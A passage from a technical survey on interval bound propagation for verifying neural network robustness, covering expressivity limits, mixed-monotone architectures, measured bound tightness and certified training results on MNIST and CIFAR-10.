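points, no network with one hidden layer lets IBP prove all the labels at radius α. For α = 1/2 this number is 9, and for α = 0.1 it is 25.

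Between neighbouring points the output must change by 2 over a distance of 2, so the slope alternates between at least 1 and at most -1. Each change in slope requires neurons to switch on or off, and a neuron that is on stays on all the way to one end of the line. At the first or the last point, the absolute slopes of the active neurons add up to more than 2/α. These slopes largely cancel in the network's output, but IBP adds their absolute values, so its interval over a radius of α is wide enough to include zero.

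One hidden layer is enough if we don't need IBP to prove robustness. Mirman and colleagues give a formula for a one-layer network that is robust around any number of labelled points on a line. A second hidden layer also removes the limit on how many points IBP can handle. Once we fix a radius below 1, a network like h, with one steep step for each change of label, lets IBP prove robustness at that radius around every point.

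The loss in a network with one input x and one hidden layer has a simple lower bound. The total variation of a function on an interval is the sum of all its rises and falls as x moves from one end to the other. We can write the network as a constant plus terms of the form

m · ReLU(n·x + b)

Each term only rises or only falls as x increases, so its total variation equals the width of its interval. IBP adds these widths. The total variation of a sum is at most the sum of the total variations, because rises and falls in different terms can cancel. The IBP interval is therefore at least as wide as the total variation of the whole function. The argument works for any monotone activation function, including tanh.

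Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, compare two formulas for the tent-shaped function 1 - |x - 1| on [0, 2]. Written with ReLUs, they are

t1(x) = x - 2·ReLU(x - 1)
t2(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x) - ReLU(x - 1)

The true range is [0, 1]. For t1, both parts range over [0, 2], so IBP returns [-2, 2], of width 4. For t2, both ReLUs range over [0, 1], so IBP returns [-1, 1], of width 2. The function rises by 1 and falls by 1, so its total variation is 2, and no network with one hidden layer can give a narrower IBP interval than t2.

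A deeper network can, because it can clip the output t to [0, 1]:

1 - ReLU(1 - ReLU(t))

Clipping does not change the function on [0, 2], where its values already lie in [0, 1], but it turns both IBP intervals into [0, 1], which is exact. On the smaller input interval [0.5, 1.5], the bounds are still loose, because IBP returns [0, 1] for either clipped formula and the true range is [0.5, 1]. Clipping removes only the part of an interval that lies outside the function's range on all of [0, 2].

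Clipping also requires knowing the range. In the running example, we could cap y at 2 and IBP would return the exact interval [0, 2], but only because we had already worked out that y never exceeds 2. The slices in the approximation theorem apply this idea systematically by clipping the function at many levels, so that on every box some levels are close to the true minimum and maximum.

### Functions with exact networks

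ReLU networks can compute only piecewise linear functions. Such a function of one variable has a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds on every interval if and only if it is monotone.

A function that isn't monotone takes some value v at two points and stays strictly above v, or strictly below it, everywhere between them. By the general theorem of Mirman and colleagues, IBP includes v on some interval between the two points, where the function never takes it. In the other direction, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show how to build an exact network for every monotone piecewise linear function. They write the function as a sum of clipped steps. A step that rises from 0 to β between x0 and x1 is

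β - ReLU(β - β/(x1 - x0) · ReLU(x - x0))

The variable x occurs only once in each step, so IBP is exact for each one. It is also exact for their sum, because every step is lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end.

Even for monotone functions, the choice of network affects how tight the interval bounds are. The smaller of x and 1 can be written as x - ReLU(x - 1), for which IBP returns [-1, 2] on [0, 2]. It can also be written as 1 - ReLU(1 - x), for which IBP returns the exact range, [0, 1].

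Tighter methods are exact for more functions of one input. For |x| on [-1, 1], written as a sum of two ReLUs, the triangle relaxation gives the exact range, [0, 1], while IBP gives [0, 2]. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation and both simple versions of CROWN, with lower slopes fixed at 0 or at 1, can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function. With the slope fixed at 0, only one network in their standard one-layer form works for a given function. With the triangle relaxation, each ReLU can face either direction, so the number of suitable networks doubles with each kink. A joint relaxation of a whole layer can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input.

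Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network that computes the two-input function max(x, y) makes even the triangle relaxation exact on every box. IBP is never tighter than the triangle relaxation, so it can't be exact on every box either. Yet the function is convex and never decreases when either input increases, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

The proof looks at a very small square centred on the line x = y. A finite network has only finitely many places where ReLUs switch, so we can choose the square such that every ReLU either doesn't switch there or switches exactly along this line. Within the square, the network can then be replaced by

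y + ReLU(x - y)

without making the relaxation any looser. On the square where both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation of this formula allows 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1. The same relative error occurs on squares of every size, so adding neurons or layers can't remove it. A program that treats the maximum as one operation, as for max pooling, avoids the problem.

### Mixed-monotone networks

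Fingerhut and colleagues design an architecture around monotone functions. Their network is a difference of two subnetworks,

f(x) = P(x) - N(x)

in which no output falls when an input rises. Both subnetworks have only non-negative weights and use activation functions that never decrease. For a box with lower corner l and upper corner u, an enclosure of the output is therefore

[P(l) - N(u), P(u) - N(l)]

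Functions that admit bounds of this kind are called mixed-monotone. A program can compute the bounds by running the network at two corners of the box. IBP gives the same interval on this architecture, because IBP is exact for each subnetwork and all the excess comes from the final subtraction.

If ReLU were the only activation function, both subnetworks would be convex, so Fingerhut and colleagues use ReLU(x) for a third of the neurons, -ReLU(-x) for another third and tanh for the rest. They keep the weights non-negative by taking each weight's absolute value. When they instead periodically reset negative weights to zero during training, a third of the weights ended up at zero and the network became much less accurate.

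They also prove a lower bound that extends the total variation to several inputs. Take a chain of points in the box along which no coordinate ever falls, and add up the absolute changes of f from each point to the next. From one point to the next, f changes by at most the rise of P plus the rise of N. Over the whole chain these rises add up to at most

P(u) - P(l) + N(u) - N(l)

which is exactly the width of the enclosure. The width is therefore at least the largest sum that any chain can reach. For a given box, some pair of monotone functions attains this bound, though the proof doesn't show that a network of reasonable size can compute them. For the tent function, t2 is the optimal difference, with P(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x) and N(x) = ReLU(x - 1).

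On the running example, this architecture gives no tighter bounds than IBP on the original network. Along the chain (-1, -1), (0, -1), (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), the output y takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and 2, so its absolute changes add up to 4. Every mixed-monotone network of this form that computes y therefore has an enclosure at least 4 wide, twice the true width. This lower bound applies only to differences of two monotone functions. Fingerhut and colleagues mention that more general forms can be tighter, and the clipped tent is an example.

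They tested the architecture on small regression tasks: a wavy function of one input, a pendulum and a system of two water tanks. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain. Restricting the weights lowered the mean R² by at most about 0.01 compared with an unconstrained network.

The width of a network's enclosure is easy to compute and differentiate, so training can penalise it directly. Without a penalty, the average tightness was 0.55 for the wavy function and 0.53 for the tanks. With a small penalty, it rose to 0.98 and 1.00 with no real loss of accuracy. A penalty a hundred times larger gave a tightness of 1.00 for both but lowered R² to 0.94 and 0.86. At that point the bounds couldn't get any tighter, so training could reduce the penalty only by flattening the function.

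The tightness can be near 1 even for a wavy function, although the enclosure can't be narrower than the total variation. On an input interval without a turning point, the total variation equals the width of the range. Around a symmetric peak it is twice that width, so the tightness there can't exceed 1/2. But the function changes little near a smooth peak, and Fingerhut and colleagues average the widths over all input intervals before dividing, so intervals around peaks have little effect on the result.

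They also compared IBP with tighter methods on mixed-monotone networks trained on the wavy function without the penalty. The input intervals had a radius of 0.05.

| Layers | IBP | Zonotopes | CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

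IBP was by far the loosest method on the shallow networks, but on the deepest ones it was tighter than zonotopes and CROWN. Those methods add an error at every nonlinear layer, while IBP on this architecture loses precision only in the last subtraction. α-CROWN remained the tightest, but at eight layers it took about 20,000 times as long as running the network at two corners. Running the network at two corners was also about ten times faster than the IBP software, even though IBP needs roughly the same arithmetic, so part of the difference is probably software overhead.

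The advantage over zonotopes is less certain when the network has many inputs. With 20 inputs, the tightness was 0.93 for the mixed-monotone network and 0.56 for zonotopes on an unconstrained network. With 100 inputs, the figures were 0.86 and 0.003, but the unconstrained network had failed to learn the function well in at least one run. Fingerhut and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that they don't use such cases to compare methods.

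The last experiment applied a network for the tanks repeatedly, using the enclosure from each time step as the input box for the next. The mixed-monotone bounds stayed close to the sampled outputs, while the zonotope bounds for an unconstrained network with eight layers grew without limit. Fuller tanks at one time step never lead to emptier tanks at the next, so the function to be learned is itself monotone, which makes the tanks a favourable case. None of the tests involved a classifier or images.

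## How loose the bounds are in practice, and what training changes

On small regression tasks, mixed-monotone networks reached a tightness near 1 with almost no loss of accuracy. The tightness of image classifiers, however, ranges from about 0.001 to 0.98, depending on the training method, and the tightest ones make many more mistakes on ordinary images.

### Measuring tightness

Measuring tightness exactly requires solving a mixed-integer linear program with a binary variable for every unstable ReLU, which is feasible only for small networks. Mao and colleagues therefore measure local tightness in most of their experiments, using the activation pattern at the centre of the box for the whole box.

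Mao and colleagues found that the two measures nearly agreed on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They repeated the check on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a three-layer network. The error stayed below 0.3% after adversarial training, but after IBP training local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high. The perturbation they call large, ε = 0.01, is smaller than 8/255 (about 0.031), not greater as they state. The check therefore supports their figures for the smaller of the two usual radii, 2/255 (about 0.008), better than those for 8/255. Errors of a few percent would hardly matter at either radius, because tightness differs between training methods by factors of ten or a hundred.

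### Random starting weights

Before training, a network's weights are random. For two linear layers with d neurons between them and normally distributed weights, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about

√(π / (2d))

Here tightness is the average width of the hull divided by the average width of the IBP box. Making the hidden layer four times as wide halves it. Adding depth reduces it more, because each further pair of layers multiplies it by at most the tightness of a network with one hidden layer. With seven layers and 500 neurons in each hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP intervals are at least 5,700 times too wide. In untrained convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, measured tightness also fell as a power of the width and exponentially with the depth, both with and without ReLUs.

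The size of the intervals is a separate problem. A common initialization rule draws the weights of a layer with n inputs from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, which keeps ordinary signals at about the same size from layer to layer. The average absolute weight is then about 1.13/√n. The centre-radius rule adds up n of these, so the layer multiplies the radius by about 1.13·√n. ReLU then roughly halves the average radius. For n = 500, the radius grows by a factor of about 12.6 per layer, and by about 4 million over six layers. An input box of radius 2/255 grows to a radius of about 31,000, so a loss computed from these bounds is useless at the start of training.

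Shi and colleagues call these "exploded bounds" in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). They start from smaller random weights, chosen so that the radius stays about constant from layer to layer. By the calculation above, this requires an average absolute weight of 2/n, which for n = 500 is 0.004 instead of 0.05. They also found that IBP training leaves too many ReLUs inactive. Inactive ReLUs add no width to later layers, but they also contribute nothing to the classification, so Shi and colleagues add a penalty early in training and put batch normalisation before every ReLU. The original IBP method had to increase ε slowly over hundreds of passes through the training data. With the new techniques, Mao and colleagues needed 20 passes for this phase on MNIST and 80 on CIFAR-10.

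As in linear networks, smaller weights don't make the bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues confirmed this on networks with these starting weights. As they made the networks deeper, the loss computed from the IBP bounds fell slightly, but tightness fell exponentially.

### Training on interval bounds

Ordinary training lowers a loss that depends on the network's output at each training image. If d1, d2 and so on are the scores of the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, the usual loss is

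ln(1 + e^(d1) + e^(d2) + ...)

IBP training replaces each score difference in the loss with the upper end of its IBP interval over the box around the image. In the small classifier built from the running example, the only score difference is -1.2 at the centre of the input box and at most -0.3 anywhere in the box, while its IBP upper bound is 0.6. The loss is therefore 0.26 at the centre, 0.55 at the worst input and 1.04 with the IBP bound. About half of the IBP loss comes from excess width, which training can remove by changing the weights.

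We can see how in a network of two linear layers with one adjustable weight t:

a1 = x1 + t·x2
a2 = x1 - t·x2
y = a1 + a2

The output is 2·x1 for every t, so an ordinary loss does not depend on t and ordinary training does not change it. But with both inputs in [-1, 1], the IBP interval has radius 2 + 2·|t|. Training with a loss that grows with this radius moves t towards zero, and the tightness rises from 1/2 at t = 1 to 1 at t = 0.

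Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear networks under certain conditions, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the input box never lowers the tightness. One condition is that the weights of the merged network change relatively more slowly than the products of absolute weights that determine the IBP box. Much of the result follows from this assumption, since the ratio of hull to IBP box rises if the IBP box shrinks faster. Measurements on trained ReLU networks are stronger evidence.

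### Tightness after training

The table shows Mao and colleagues' measurements on a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training method | Tightness, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
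|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | - | 0.007 | 69.3% | - |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Adversarial training searches each box for an input with a high loss and trains on that input, without computing any bounds. COLT combines this with a relaxation tighter than IBP. IBP-R uses IBP bounds only as a mild penalty, and SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around the high-loss input that such a search finds.

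The IBP interval was about a thousand times as wide as the hull after adversarial training for 2/255, but only 2% wider after IBP training for 8/255. This comparison leaves out ordinary training. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained small networks with values of ε from 0.00001 to 0.05 and found that adversarial training hardly affected tightness at any of them. At the lowest value, adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training, so ordinary training probably gives very loose bounds too.

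IBP training also changes the effect of depth. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers for ε = 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could prove robust. This share was highest at seven layers. Tightness fell with depth up to seven layers, then rose again while accuracy dropped. They conclude that training constrains the weights of very deep networks too heavily. Accuracy kept rising with width, though by less and less, while tightness fell slowly. In a fully connected network for MNIST, widening six hidden layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9% and lowered tightness from 0.87 to 0.80.

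For larger classifiers, the gains from width were small. Mao and colleagues report that doubling the width of the standard seven-layer network raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18% for IBP and from 62.84% to 63.28% for SABR. For IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width helped in all settings.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

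*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) trained the standard seven-layer network with all the main methods, using the same code and careful tuning. After ordinary training, the network classified 91.27% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 88.67% for ε = 2/255 and 78.71% for 8/255, and IBP training lowered it to 67.49% and 48.51%. Training for robustness against attacks therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 and 13 percentage points, and using IBP to make the robustness provable lowered it by another 21 and 30.

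In return, a complete verifier could certify almost every image on which attacks failed. For the network trained with IBP at 2/255, attacks failed on 56.10% of the images and the verifier certified 55.99%. For the adversarially trained network, attacks failed on 72.41% of the test set, but the same verifier certified none of the first ten images, even with up to 1,000 seconds for each. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, an easy task for a network of this size, IBP training reduced ordinary accuracy only from 99.50% to 98.87%.

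The theorem on linear networks helps to explain why training for tight bounds reduces accuracy. Tight bounds require nearly all paths between an input and an output to have the same sign, which makes it hard for an image classifier to use the same pixel as evidence for a class in one context and against it in another.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse

Researchers have often found that tighter relaxations train worse networks, even though they need less distortion of the weights. Mao and colleagues report that Jovanović and colleagues traced this in 2022 to harder optimisation problems, and *CTBENCH* summarises their explanation as discontinuity and sensitivity of the loss.

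CROWN bounds can change discontinuously with the weights. A common version of CROWN's rule for an unstable ReLU sets the slope of the lower line to 1 if the upper end of the input interval is further from zero than the lower end, and to 0 otherwise. In the running example, both intervals are [-2, 2], exactly at the switching point, so a tiny change in the weights can switch both slopes from 0 to 1 and make the lower bound on y jump from 0 to -2. Gradient descent relies on small steps having small effects, which isn't the case here. IBP bounds have no such jumps because they consist of sums, products and absolute values of weights, followed by ReLU, all of which are continuous.

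However, whether tighter relaxations do worse than IBP depends on the radius. In *CTBENCH*, CROWN-IBP had a lower certified accuracy than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%) but a higher one at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%). The table above shows the same reversal for COLT. The tuning experiments in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also fit this pattern. CROWN-IBP can move gradually from linear bounds to IBP bounds during training. At 8/255, it worked best when training ended on almost pure IBP bounds, while at 2/255 it worked best when the linear bounds kept more weight. Sudden changes of slope may matter less at the smaller radius because a smaller box leaves fewer ReLUs unstable.

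### Certified networks with loose intervals

A network can be proved robust even if its tightness is low. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 in Mao and colleagues' table was trained with IBP-R and has a tightness of only 0.033. The proofs come from a complete verifier, because IBP alone could prove very little about this network.

For such a verifier, the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the excess width of the final IBP interval. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues estimated this number by sampling 50 inputs in each box and counting the ReLUs that switched. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, IBP training left a third as many unstable ReLUs as a strong adversarial training method did. A moderate amount of IBP training can therefore make verification feasible without making the intervals tight.

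Recent methods adjust this amount. SABR multiplies the radius of the box by a factor λ between 0 and 1. The smaller box doesn't cover all the inputs, so the loss is no longer a sound upper bound. Later proofs are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network on the full box. In Mao and colleagues' experiment at 2/255, reducing λ from 1 raised both ordinary and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness fell below 0.5. Tightness depended mainly on the size of the box used in training, λ·ε, and much less on ε itself. MTL-IBP keeps the full box but takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and an adversarial loss.

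*CTBENCH* compares tightness and certified accuracy across these methods. At the small radii on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, ranking the certified networks from loosest to tightest IBP bounds also ranked them from highest to lowest certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. This holds only among networks trained for certification, since purely adversarial training gives loose bounds and almost no proofs. At the large radii, tightness was much higher for all methods and no longer predicted which network was best, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

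### Current accuracy on CIFAR-10

Every certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing methods at one setting each can be misleading. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tries 300 settings for each method and keeps those that no other setting beats on both measures. For each method, it compares two settings with results from the literature, and the table shows the setting with the higher certified accuracy.

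| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods score much higher than plain IBP on both measures. Another SABR setting reached 81.96% ordinary accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy. At 8/255, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy in the table, and the newer methods gain only a few points of ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues' version of IBP reached 34.97% certified accuracy at this radius in 2021, and methods based on IBP have hardly improved on that in five years.

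These figures are probably too high as estimates for new images, because the researchers chose the settings by their results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they used separate validation images to choose the settings, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Some of the difference may be because a fifth of the training images were set aside for validation.

Other kinds of methods may also reach higher figures than these. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to help train certified ones, and reports gains at 2/255 comparable to the best earlier advances. It omits 8/255 from its comparison because methods based on Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the outputs can change, are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

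Longer verification would probably add little. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best settings on CIFAR-10 unchanged and reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 to 208 hours.

### Surrogate models trained for tight bounds

Engineers also use ReLU networks as surrogate models, which replace a complicated function inside an optimisation problem such as the design of a chemical process. They then search for the best input by solving a mixed-integer linear program like the one used for exact verification. The constants in this program come from IBP intervals, so loose intervals can make it very slow to solve.

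*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) adds penalties to the training loss to prevent this. One penalty is the average width of the IBP intervals that enter the hidden ReLUs. Another measures how far each ReLU is from being stable. It equals the distance from zero to the nearer end of the ReLU's input interval if that interval contains zero, and 0 otherwise. The intervals [-1, 3] and [1, 5] have the same width, but the stability penalty is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. A ReLU with the second interval is stable, so it needs no yes-or-no variable.

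Rescaling can lower both penalties without making the problem easier. If we divide the weights and constants of the last hidden layer by 10 and multiply the output weights by 10, the network computes the same function. The penalties for that layer fall to a tenth, but the relaxation of the output is as loose as before.

Tsay's third penalty measures the looseness of the output directly, by comparing the network's output at a training input with the output that the triangle relaxation allows there. In the running example, these are 2 and 3 at the input (1, 0), so the gap is 1. This penalty requires solving linear programs during training, though Tsay found that solving them for a single training input per step can be enough. To save time, Tsay treats the IBP intervals as constants when computing the penalty's gradient, and the width penalty partly makes up for the omission.

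In tests on standard functions and a planning problem under uncertainty, the penalties cut solving times by up to four orders of magnitude compared with training without any penalty, while the networks remained competitive in accuracy. The usual penalties on large weights may achieve some of this gain, since Tsay notes that they can also narrow the intervals.
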